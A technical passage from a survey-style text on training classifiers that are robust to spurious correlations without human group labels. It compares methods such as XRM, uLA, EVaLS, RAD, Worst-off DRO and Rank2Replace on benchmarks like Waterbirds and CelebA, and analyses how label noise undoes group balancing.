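If the first twin's half contains a waterbird on land, the second twin has never trained on that image. It has learned to associate land with landbirds, so it predicts "landbird" with 95% confidence. The image's label will very probably become "landbird", and the first twin then trains on it with that label. The first twin now has one fewer of the rare examples that would have taught it to rely on the bird, so it relies more on backgrounds and changes more labels in the second twin's half. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. In the ideal case, both twins end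 up classifying every common image correctly and every rare one incorrectly.

The twins have hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. XRM tries ten settings and keeps the one with the most labels that differ from the originals at the end of training, because a changed label suggests reliance on the spurious feature. A pair that got an entire class wrong would also have a high count, so Pezeshki and colleagues discard such cases. On Waterbirds, the count closely tracked the final model's worst-group accuracy.

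XRM then puts each image in one environment if either twin misclassifies it and in the other if both are right. The rule also works for validation images, since neither twin trained on them. Combining the two environments with the class labels gives four groups for a two-class task. The researchers train a model on the inferred groups with Group DRO or a similar method, and choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups in the validation set. They use human group labels only to score the finished model on the test set.

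### How close XRM comes to human labels

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for Group DRO, reweighting (which gives each group equal weight) and subsampling (which cuts every group to the size of the smallest). "Human" means the method used human-annotated groups for both training and validation. MetaShift and ImageNetBG are further photograph collections.

| Dataset | Group DRO, human | Group DRO, XRM | Reweighting, human | Reweighting, XRM | Subsampling, human | Subsampling, XRM |
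|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 77.7 |
| CelebA | 88.3 | 89.1 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| MultiNLI | 73.4 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 52.4 | 72.0 |
| CivilComments | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Coloured MNIST | 10.1 | 69.7 | 10.3 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 65.2 |
| MetaShift | 80.3 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

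Pezeshki and colleagues claim "oracle" performance, meaning that XRM's environments work as well as true ones. Group DRO averages 78.1% over the seven datasets with XRM's environments and 70.1% with human labels. The lead comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, the averages are 79.5% with XRM and 80.1% with human labels.

The human labels on Coloured MNIST mark the designers' two environments. Colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both, so improving performance on the worse environment doesn't discourage a model from using colour. Groups that record colour are a fairer standard. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave such groups to Group DRO, which reached 73.1% on a similar version of the dataset.

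The claim holds less well for the other two training methods. Excluding Coloured MNIST, XRM trails human labels by 2 points with reweighting and by 3 with subsampling. The subsampling gap would be 8 points without MultiNLI, where the runs with human labels had a standard deviation of 26 points. Subsampling discards most of the data to match the size of the smallest group, so it may be more sensitive to errors in inferring that group.

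The oracle, Group DRO with human labels, also scored lower on Waterbirds in these experiments (86.5%) than in the earlier comparison with JTT (91.4%), and DFR reached 92.9%. XRM's 88.1% therefore matches what human labels achieved under the same conditions (ten settings and no data augmentation) but is below the best known results with human labels. On MultiNLI, XRM's 72.1% is more than five points below Group DRO's best published figure. On CelebA, XRM equals the best of these results.

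Among methods without any group labels, XRM averaged 80.4% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and bias amplification averaged 79.8%. Bias amplification gives each training example an extra adjustable term that absorbs whatever the network learns fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest a larger margin for XRM by naming JTT, which averaged 58.9%, as the runner-up, although their own table includes the bias amplification result.

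They also tried XRM on environments in the original sense, where the test environment is new. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. With CORAL, which makes feature covariances similar across environments, accuracy on the hardest style was 77.7% with the true styles as environments and 77.3% with XRM's environments. A random split gave 71.6% and ERM 72.6%. XRM's environments differed from the styles. Nearly all paintings of houses were in one environment and all sketches of houses in the other, but every dog was in the same environment regardless of style. XRM's environments were a much poorer substitute for the true ones on DomainNet, which has six styles and 345 classes. True environments raised average accuracy from 31.7% to 42.0%, while XRM's raised it only to 35.9%.

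### Validating against a biased classifier

A biased classifier can also be used purely as a reference. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) first train a network by self-supervised learning, which uses images without their class labels. They then freeze its features and fit a single linear layer to predict the class. This classifier is too simple to fit every training image, and it tends to rely on the spurious feature.

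They then sort the validation images by true class and by the biased classifier's prediction, which gives $K^2$ cells for $K$ classes. If $A_{ij}$ is a candidate model's accuracy on the images of class $i$ that the biased classifier assigns to class $j$, the model's score is the average over all cells:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_{ij}.$$

If the biased classifier's predictions always matched the background, the cell of waterbirds it classifies as landbirds would contain exactly the waterbirds on land. For tasks with few classes, including Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the lowest cell accuracy instead of the average.

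uLA also uses the same predictions to train the model. Suppose 95% of the training images that the biased classifier labels as waterbirds are waterbirds. For every image with that predicted label, uLA adds $\ln 0.95$ to the model's score for "waterbird" and $\ln 0.05$ to its score for "landbird", a difference of 2.94 in favor of "waterbird". Because these terms already account for the evidence from the background, the model gains little by learning it again and has to learn features that explain what the background doesn't. uLA removes the added terms at test time.

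Without any group labels, uLA had a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. The closest comparison is LC, which corrects the scores in a similar way but chooses its settings using validation data with true group labels. LC reached 90.5% and 88.1%, which is 4.4 and 1.6 points higher. Group DRO, which uses group labels throughout, was 5.3 and 2.4 points above uLA. These gaps reflect other differences in training as well as the validation labels, and uLA's CelebA accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs.

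How well the criterion works depends on how the biased classifier was trained. Tsirigotis and colleagues ran two searches over the same range of settings on a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions as the spurious feature. The correlation between their criterion and test accuracy was 0.82 when the biased classifier used the self-supervised features and 0.69 when it was a network trained in the ordinary way, although the confidence intervals overlap. An ordinary network may fit its training set completely. It then makes few mistakes that depend on the spurious feature, so the criterion measures little more than accuracy on familiar data.

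Tsirigotis and colleagues built a task in which a model must recognise the shape of an object on a robot arm, and each shape appears in only some of the colours during training and validation. With three colours per shape, half of the balanced test set consists of combinations the model has already seen. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, scored 46.0%, ERM 47.7% and uLA 80.5%. True labels could not help to select a model because the validation set contained none of the combinations missing from training. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's lead to its self-supervised features and not to its biased classifier, which identified colour poorly.

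### Worst accuracy over inferred environments

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of how much validation labels help. Its method, EVaLS, starts with a trained ERM model and splits the validation set in two. It then retrains the last layer on the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss images of each class from one part. The high-loss images come disproportionately from the rare group and the low-loss images from the common one, so together they can form a roughly balanced set. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that a balanced choice exists if the model's scores are normally distributed within each group and either the rare group's scores are more spread out or the groups' average scores differ enough. The proof doesn't give the value of $k$, so EVaLS has to tune it.

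EVaLS chooses $k$ using the other part of the validation set. EIIL splits these images into two environments, each environment is divided into cells by class label, and EVaLS keeps the value of $k$ with the highest worst-cell accuracy. A variant, EVaLS-GL, differs only in tuning with the true group labels. The third dataset in the table, UrbanCars, has two spurious attributes, one of them unannotated.

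| Dataset | Selection by inferred environments (%) | Selection by true groups (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 89.4 ± 0.3 | −1.0 |
| CelebA | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | +0.7 |
| UrbanCars | 82.1 ± 0.9 | 83.5 ± 1.7 | −1.4 |

The differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but JTT lost 24 points or more when average accuracy replaced the group labels. Waterbirds is again an easy test, since balancing the classes in its validation set also balances the groups. On CelebA, class balancing gave LaBonte and colleagues only 73.7%, so EVaLS's 85.3% is better evidence that choosing images by their loss works.

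Ghaznavi and colleagues don't apply EVaLS to MultiNLI or CivilComments because the environments that EIIL infers there are too alike to reveal that a model neglects one group. They measured how much the rare group's share differs between the two environments inferred within a class. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with strong spurious correlations, but it was 0.8 points in the CivilComments class that has a rare group, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two MultiNLI classes. Someone without group labels couldn't make this measurement and would have to decide on other grounds whether EVaLS suits the data.

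### When the spurious feature is not learned first

XRM, uLA and EVaLS all assume that an ordinary or deliberately simple classifier learns the spurious feature before the invariant one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using four versions of Coloured MNIST. In all four, colour is easier to learn than shape, but they differ in which feature is invariant and which is more reliable in the training data.

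| Invariant feature | Reliability in training, shape / colour (%) | ERM, test (%) | XRM with Group DRO, test (%) | Invariant feature alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 / 85 | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Shape | 85 / 75 | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Colour | 85 / 75 | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| Colour | 75 / 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |

XRM does well whenever shape is the invariant feature and badly whenever colour is. The reliability of the features affects it much less than it affects EIIL, which failed once shape predicted the class clearly better than colour. In either case, XRM's twin networks learn colour first and reinforce it. The first and last rows have identical pooled training data, as do the middle two, so a user couldn't tell from those data whether to run XRM or keep the ERM model. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the impossibility theorem, and recommend XRM for problems where the feature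 that a network learns fastest is likely to be a shortcut. That is a reasonable guess for birds on backgrounds, but it depends on prior knowledge about birds.

With several spurious features, the assumption can hold for one and fail for another. Suppose colour matches the class in 95% of images and a second spurious feature, style, matches it in 75%, independently of colour. A first model that relies on colour alone will misclassify the images with misleading colours. Style matches the class in 75% of both the misclassified images and the rest, so it looks invariant, and a method that balances the inferred groups will remove the advantage of using colour but not the advantage of using style.

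Labels that record only one of the two features have the same weakness. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which the class depends on a photograph in the top half of the image. The bottom half holds a digit or a garment (the style), tinted red or green. Style matched the class 75% of the time, and they varied how often colour did. DFR received labels for style but not for colour. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 34.55% lower than that of a version with both sets of labels. EVaLS-GL, which used the style labels only for tuning, did better than DFR with style labels alone, and EVaLS, which used no labels for either feature, did better still.

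EVaLS worked here because the model had learned both spurious features in ordinary training, so the high-loss images included exceptions to each. The experiment's design also favoured EVaLS, since the labels recorded the weaker shortcut when colour was at 95%. EVaLS also scored higher on UrbanCars, though by a smaller margin, with 82.1% compared with 79.6% for DFR and 73.1% for Group DRO.

### Mislabelled images look like rare ones

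A classifier's prediction can also be counted as wrong because the image is mislabelled. Suppose a photograph of a landbird in a forest is labelled as a waterbird. A model that relies on backgrounds will confidently predict landbird, and its loss will be high. The same happens with a real waterbird in a forest, so the loss alone can't distinguish the mislabelled landbird from the real waterbird.

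If 10% of the class labels in Waterbirds were wrong at random, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", along with about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land. Seven in eight images labelled as waterbirds on land would then be mislabelled, and a method that gives these images extra weight would teach the model to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

True background labels don't solve this, because each group combines a background with a recorded class, and the recorded class is wrong. To measure the effect, Jo and colleagues randomly flipped class labels in the training data and compared four methods. AFR retrains the last layer, giving more weight to images whose recorded class had a low probability under the first model. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. Jo and colleagues proposed POTER themselves. The table gives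 worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 10% | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

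When a tenth of the labels were wrong, AFR lost 30 points on Waterbirds, and Group DRO lost 18 despite having group labels for every image.

Jo and colleagues then confined the errors to the rare groups. With 10% of the labels in those groups wrong, KNN-RAD had a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. With 60% wrong, it managed only 7.5% and 63.7%, while POTER still reached 78.3% and 84.8%. The two rare groups of Waterbirds together have only 240 training images, so 60% of them is about 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set. Someone checking a random sample of images could easily conclude that such a dataset was clean. Correction by neighbours probably fails because images in a rare group resemble each other, so once most of their labels are wrong, a majority vote among neighbours overrides the correct ones.

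POTER weights training images by comparing them with clean validation images from the rare groups, not by their loss. Within each class, it matches training images to these reference images so that the total distance is as small as possible, using features from a network that has never trained on the task. Images that increase this total get less weight. For example, a landbird in a forest mislabeled "waterbird" is far from the reference images of real waterbirds on land, so it gets less weight. POTER requires validation images with correct class and group labels, which the methods in this section are meant to avoid.

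Jo and colleagues did not test XRM, uLA or EVaLS, but there is reason to expect mislabelled images to cause problems. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, an earlier method, is like XRM in that it trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the other half. CrossSplit treats such a mistake as evidence that the recorded label is wrong and corrects it, whereas XRM treats it as evidence of a rare group. XRM's rule for choosing hyperparameters also favours settings that change more labels, so it would count the mislabelled images as successes.

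XRM's good result on Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, doesn't remove this worry. The colour there depends on the label after flipping, so a model that relies on colour is as accurate on mislabelled digits as on the others. In a photograph, the background goes with the real bird even when the label is wrong, so a model that relies on the background will tend to misclassify mislabelled photographs.

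### Creating environments instead of inferring them

One can avoid reading groups off errors altogether by producing new environments from the images. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, use transformations with an adjustable setting $\gamma$, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of the link between colour and class. Their method, UAED, learns which settings to train on. It adjusts a probability distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over $\gamma$ together with the model's parameters $\theta$:

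$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\big[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\big] + \eta\, P(\theta;\Pi_\phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0).$$

$R^{e(\gamma)}$ is the loss on images transformed with setting $\gamma$, and $P$ is the penalty of an existing method, such as IRM's. The last term keeps the distribution close to a starting distribution $\Pi_0$, because minimising the loss over the distribution as well as the model favours easy settings. On Coloured MNIST, UAED settled on images whose colour disagreed with the class about 35% of the time. Without the last term, the figure dropped to 20%, where colour predicts the class better, and test accuracy fell from 72.3% to 67.5%.

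IRM with the two usual environments reached 66.8% on the same test, so adapting the environments gained 5.5 points. IRM with two hand-picked environments, in which colour disagreed with the class 20% and 80% of the time, reached 72.2%, just as good as UAED. On rotated digits the gain was 28 points, from 65.8% to 94.2%. UAED trained almost evenly on all the angles, including those in the test, while IRM trained only on upright digits and digits turned by 90 degrees.

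The gains on Waterbirds were smaller. With a small network, worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 78% for REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, and from 73% to 75% for CORAL. Group DRO stayed at 78%. With a larger network, adaptive Group DRO reached 87.8%, compared with 86.0% for Group DRO, a figure Matymov and colleagues took from earlier work.

Matymov and colleagues describe UAED as needing no predefined groups, but somebody has to choose the transformations. Varying the link between background and bird requires already suspecting that the background is a misleading cue and being able to change it. The researchers also used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training on Waterbirds, so their results there depend on group labels in the same way as JTT's.

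## Wrong, missing and machine-made labels

Group DRO and DFR get their best results on bird and face datasets by using correct group labels. Outside such datasets, some labels will be wrong and many will be missing.

Even a few wrong labels can do a lot of harm when one group is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bird photographs show a bird on an unusual background, and a random 10% of the background labels are wrong. Of the 50 unusual photographs, 45 keep the correct label, but 95 of the 950 ordinary ones are wrongly marked as unusual. Only 45 of the 140 photographs marked as unusual, or 32%, really are.

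To balance the groups by these labels, we keep all 140 photographs marked as unusual and draw another 140 from the 860 marked as ordinary. About one of those drawn will be an unusual photograph that was mislabelled, so the balanced set has about 46 unusual photographs among 280, which is 16% instead of the intended 50%.

Nearly all of the harm comes from ordinary photographs marked as unusual. If the labeller's only mistake had been to miss 5 of the 50 unusual photographs, all 45 marked ones would be genuine and the balanced set would still be about half unusual. Rechecking only the 140 marked photographs out of 1,000 could therefore repair most of the damage.

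### How noise undoes balancing

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derived a general formula for this effect. Their model has two equally common classes and two backgrounds. Each of the two minority groups has a share $\pi$ of the data, and each of the two majority groups has a share $\tfrac12 - \pi$. If a random fraction $p$ of the background labels is wrong, each minority group appears to have the share

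$$\pi_{\text{noisy}} = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi\right),$$

and its true share after balancing is

$$\pi_{\text{bal}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\,\pi_{\text{noisy}}} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_{\text{noisy}}\right)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.025$ and $p = 0.1$, these come to 0.07 and 0.082, so the two minority groups together make up 16% of the balanced set, as in the example. These formulas describe the downsampling used with XRM. With unlimited data, upweighting each group by the inverse of its apparent share gives the same model.

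Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0 to one half, where the labels are coin tosses and balancing does no better than ERM. The proof covers linear classifiers trained with squared loss. It assumes that every group's features have the same symmetric spread, and that the difference between the classes is unrelated to the difference between the backgrounds. Let $a$ be the distance between the classes and $b$ the distance between the backgrounds, both in standard deviations. If the features are normally distributed, worst-group accuracy is

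$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2 - c\,b^2}{2\sqrt{a^2 + c^2 b^2}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1 - 4\pi_{\text{bal}}}{1 + 2\pi_{\text{bal}}(1 - 2\pi_{\text{bal}})\,b^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the background. With equal groups, $\pi_{\text{bal}}$ is one quarter and $c$ is zero. The table applies these formulas to a minority of 5%, with $a = b = 3$.

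| Background labels that are wrong (%) | Marked minority examples that are genuine (%) | Minority share after balancing (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 93 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 89 |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 84 |
| 20 | 17 | 9 | 77 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 68 |

When the error rate equals the minority's share of the data, half of the examples marked as minority are marked wrongly. Label errors affect a larger minority much less. If the minority made up 25% of the data, a 10% error rate would still leave 75% of the marked examples genuine, and the minority's share after balancing would be 39%.

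Label noise can also change which feature a model follows. In the two-feature example that explained DFR, the bird had a weight of 2.20 and the background a weight of 2.94. Balancing with correct labels lowers the background's weight to 0. With 10% of the labels wrong, it falls only to 1.63, but this is still below the bird's weight, so the prediction follows the bird when the two disagree. With 20% wrong, the background's weight is 2.27, so the prediction follows the background instead, as it did before balancing.

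### RAD and the cost of ignoring the labels

Stromberg and colleagues proposed RAD (regularized annotation of domains) to avoid relying on noisy annotations. It fits a linear classifier to the features of a network trained with ERM, using a strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that sets most of them to zero. Because the data are unbalanced, the few features with nonzero weights tend to be the spurious ones. If this classifier gets an example wrong, RAD marks it as a minority example. It then retrains the network's last layer, counting the marked examples more heavily.

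The researchers compared RAD against group downsampling and group upweighting on five datasets. They took half of the validation set, corrupted up to 20% of its domain annotations (the background, gender or similar attribute) without changing the class labels, and retrained the last layer on it. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first for downsampling and then for upweighting. RAD does not use the annotations in training, so its accuracy is the same at every noise level.

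| Dataset | No noise | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 / 86.1 | 84.1 / 82.6 | 83.0 / 82.4 | 81.7 / 81.7 | 78.8 / 78.7 | 83.5 |
| MultiNLI | 73.2 / 74.3 | 68.0 / 69.2 | 65.9 / 66.2 | 64.9 / 65.3 | 65.3 / 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Coloured MNIST | 95.7 / 95.2 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 94.3 / 94.0 | 93.9 / 93.5 | 93.2 / 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Waterbirds | 92.1 / 90.9 | 91.7 / 91.0 | 92.1 / 91.0 | 92.2 / 90.9 | 92.4 / 90.9 | 92.5 |
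| CivilComments | 80.7 / 81.1 | 80.4 / 81.0 | 81.1 / 80.9 | 81.1 / 80.8 | 81.3 / 80.7 | 81.6 |

The table only partly supports Stromberg and colleagues' claim that RAD outperforms annotation-based methods with just 5% noise. At 5%, RAD beats upweighting but not downsampling on CelebA, and downsampling but not upweighting on MultiNLI. It beats both from 10% on these two datasets and from 15% on Coloured MNIST (a version without flipped class labels).

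RAD is ahead at every noise level on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but noise has little effect on either dataset. The Waterbirds validation set has as many land backgrounds as water backgrounds in each class, so wrong background labels can't unbalance it. On CivilComments, balancing the classes without any group labels also reaches 81.6%.

Noise did the most damage on MultiNLI, where making 10% of the annotations wrong removed nearly all the benefit of balancing (retraining without any balancing gives about 65%). The group sizes may explain this. The spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never", and the validation set has 613 entailed sentence pairs with a negation and 26,949 without. If 5% of the annotations are wrong, only 30% of the pairs marked "entailed, with negation" are marked correctly. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women, so at the same error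 rate 55% of the images marked as blond men are marked correctly.

The type of penalty in RAD's first step strongly affects accuracy on some datasets. When Stromberg and colleagues replaced the original penalty with one on squared weights, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. Accuracy hardly changed on Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST.

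The comparison leaves out DFR's averaging over ten balanced samples. In a separate test on CelebA, averaging raised the accuracy of downsampling from 84.1% to 87.3% with correct labels, but only from 76.9% to 77.3% with 20% noise. Averaging reduces the variation from random sampling but can't correct a bias that all ten samples share.

RAD's settings also depend on group labels. Stromberg and colleagues tuned every method on the other half of the validation set, where the annotations were correct. Someone with these labels could fit the last layer to some of them and ignore the noisy ones. On CelebA, downsampling a correctly labelled half of the validation set gave 86.1%, compared with RAD's 83.5%. The results show how damaging noisy labels can be, but not that RAD is the best use of a small clean set.

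### When only some examples have labels

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, studied training sets in which only about a tenth of the examples have group labels. Their method, Worst-off DRO, extends Group DRO by assigning the remaining examples to groups in the most damaging way that the evidence allows:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{q}\;\max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}}\;\sum_{j} q_j\, \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}\, \ell_i(w)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}}.$$

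Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$ for a model with weights $w$, $\hat g_{ij}$ is the degree to which the example belongs to group $j$, and the group weights $q_j$ add up to 1. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the assignments that agree with every known label and keep each group's share of the data within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of an estimate of that share, which can come from the labelled examples.

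Suppose no labels are known, and three examples must be divided between two groups with shares of 60% and 40%. The 60% group has room for 1.8 examples and currently has more weight relative to its size. The worst-case assignment gives it all of the example with the highest loss and 80% of the next, and the rest goes to the other group. Examples with high losses therefore go to the groups with the most weight relative to their size. Without the limit on group sizes, every example would go to the same group, whatever its loss.

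If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on Group DRO's loss with the true labels, so lowering it also limits that loss. But this guarantee is weak for very rare groups. With the 508 labelled Waterbirds images, the bound that Lokhande and colleagues use requires a tolerance of about 6 percentage points to cover the error in one group's estimated share with 95% confidence. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data, so the range for their share would include zero.

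The table shows accuracy on the minority group in per cent. The Adult dataset contains census records. The task is to predict income, and the groups are combinations of race and sex. Coloured MNIST here has three groups, and the link between colour and class is reversed in one of them.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 60 | 13 | 68 | 45 |
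| Group DRO, labelled examples only | About 10% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 40 |
| Worst-off DRO | About 10% | 65 | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Group DRO | All | 83 | 50 | 82 | 80 |

Training Group DRO on only the labelled 10% of examples did worse than ERM on three of the datasets, because discarding the other 90% hurt performance more than the labels helped. Worst-off DRO used all the examples and beat ERM on every dataset. It closed 70% of the gap between ERM and fully labelled Group DRO on Coloured MNIST, but only 22% on Waterbirds, 21% on Adult and 11% on CelebA.

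The problem on Waterbirds is probably that the labels cover too few rare images. A labelled random tenth of the training set included only five waterbirds on land. DFR reached 92.9% with the 1,199 labelled images in the validation set, 133 of which show waterbirds on land. The methods differ in other ways too, but which images are labelled can evidently matter more than how many.

Lokhande and colleagues also varied the share of labelled examples. Worst-off DRO and Group DRO on the labelled examples both improved as that share rose, and Worst-off DRO performed better while labels were scarce. Worst-off DRO stopped improving beyond a point that depended on the dataset, whereas Group DRO continued to improve until it matched the fully labelled result. Assuming the worst about the unlabelled examples therefore brings no further benefit once labels are plentiful.

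Estimating the group sizes this way requires the labels to be missing at random, which is doubtful when people can decline to state their race or sex. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data, but only half of its members answer and everyone else answers. The minority's share of the labelled examples would be 5.3%, and a tight tolerance around that figure would exclude the true assignment. Lokhande and colleagues suggest a wider tolerance in such cases. They avoid guessing each person's group because a guess may misdescribe someone or reveal what they chose to withhold.

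Worst-off DRO constrains the size of each group. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) describes a method that instead constrains what a group's members have in common. It needs no group labels in training and assumes that a simple feature, such as background or lighting, separates the groups within a class. A second model gives extra weight to examples with high losses, and a constraint keeps this model simple, for instance by making it a linear layer with small weights. The simple model can give more weight to all the waterbirds on land together, but it can't easily pick out a few unrelated hard images. The paper reports that the method matches Group DRO on datasets with group annotations.

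Like true background labels, though, a rule based on background can't separate mislabelled landbirds from real waterbirds on land.

### Rank2Replace

A vision-language model, which learns from pictures and text together and can answer questions about an image, can also fill in missing labels. Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) tested such labels in *Rank2Replace* as part of evaluating a method that uses a vision-language model differently.

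Rank2Replace uses a pretrained network to divide each image into seven regions, called slots, and describe each slot with 256 numbers. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL by default, ranks the slots by how much evidence they contain for the task. During training, Rank2Replace keeps the image's class label and top slot, and replaces the other six slots with those of the same rank from a random image. A small network then learns to predict the class from the resulting mixture.

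On Waterbirds, the top slot should show the bird, and most of the other slots should show the background. About 74% of the training images have land backgrounds, so after replacement both classes should appear with land about 74% of the time, and the background should no longer help to predict the class.

Feng and colleagues used four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) and NICO++ (60 kinds of object in six environments). For NICO++, they trained models on four environments and tested them on the other two, using three different splits. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with ordinary training, 55.5% with the slots in ranked order, and 65.3% with ranked order and slot replacement. Replacing slots after a random ranking lowered it to 36.1%, because this often removed the bird or animal itself.

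This method uses no environment labels, but a person still has to know which features might mislead the classifier. The Waterbirds prompt specifies a ranking that is "robust to background changes" and adds that water, vegetation and sky alone are not evidence. The CelebA prompt excludes the face, skin and beard.

### True, corrupted and machine-made labels compared

Feng and colleagues then trained models with five methods that need environment labels: IRM, Group DRO, CORAL, DFR and SCER. SCER penalises a network for relying on directions in its features that separate environments within a class, and rewards it for relying on directions that separate classes. All the methods used the same frozen slot features. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four datasets, as the share of corrupted training labels increases.

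| Method | True labels | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 61.3 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 42.7 |
| Group DRO | 55.7 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| SCER | 49.4 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 44.6 | 47.4 | 45.8 |
| DFR | 62.5 | 54.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

CORAL's accuracy fell from 42.1% at 10% noise to 38.3% at 50%. Across the five methods, corrupting half the labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.62 points (SCER) to 18.57 points (IRM). Average accuracy fell by only 1.38 to 4.64 points, so someone watching the average could easily miss the problem.

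IRM and DFR, the two best methods, each lost more than half of their lead over ordinary training at 10% noise. This fits the calculation with 1,000 photographs, where 10% of wrong labels removed most of the effect of balancing. IRM fell below ordinary training's 47.8% at 30% noise, and Group DRO did so at 40%, so very poor labels were worse than none for these two methods. SCER lost little because it had gained little from correct labels.

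Five vision-language models then supplied the labels. The table again shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, for the three methods that can be compared most directly across all five models in Feng and colleagues' results.

| Method | Qwen3-VL | Ministral 3 | Gemma 4 | InternVL3.5 | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| CORAL | 46.5 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 46.2 |
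| DFR | 58.7 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 61.3 |

All fifteen results are better than the same method's result with 10% random noise. The best, 61.27% for DFR with MiniCPM's labels, is 1.2 points below the 62.50% that DFR reached with true labels. Group DRO did better with MiniCPM's labels (58.2%) than with the true ones (55.7%), though the difference is within the variation between runs. SCER's result barely depended on the source of the labels, with 47.4% for Qwen3-VL's and 48.8% for Ministral's.

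Feng and colleagues don't report how often these models' labels are correct, and a model's mistakes are unlikely to be random, so we can't conclude that the models mislabel fewer than 10% of the images. A model that guesses the background from the bird would label many waterbirds on land as "water". This is the less harmful kind of mistake because it misses rare images without adding false ones.

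### What the averages conceal

Rank2Replace reached 65.28% without environment labels, higher than any of the five methods reached with true labels. Adding IRM raised this to 72.68%, while adding DFR instead gave 69.6% and Group DRO 68.0%. The environment labels for all three came from Qwen3-VL, so no person labelled the individual images for any of these Rank2Replace results.

The results differ greatly between datasets, as the worst-group accuracies below show. The NICO++ figures are averages over the three splits, and IRM, Group DRO and DFR use labels from Qwen3-VL.

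| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MetaShift (%) | NICO++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.1 | 51.7 | 43.5 | 58.8 |
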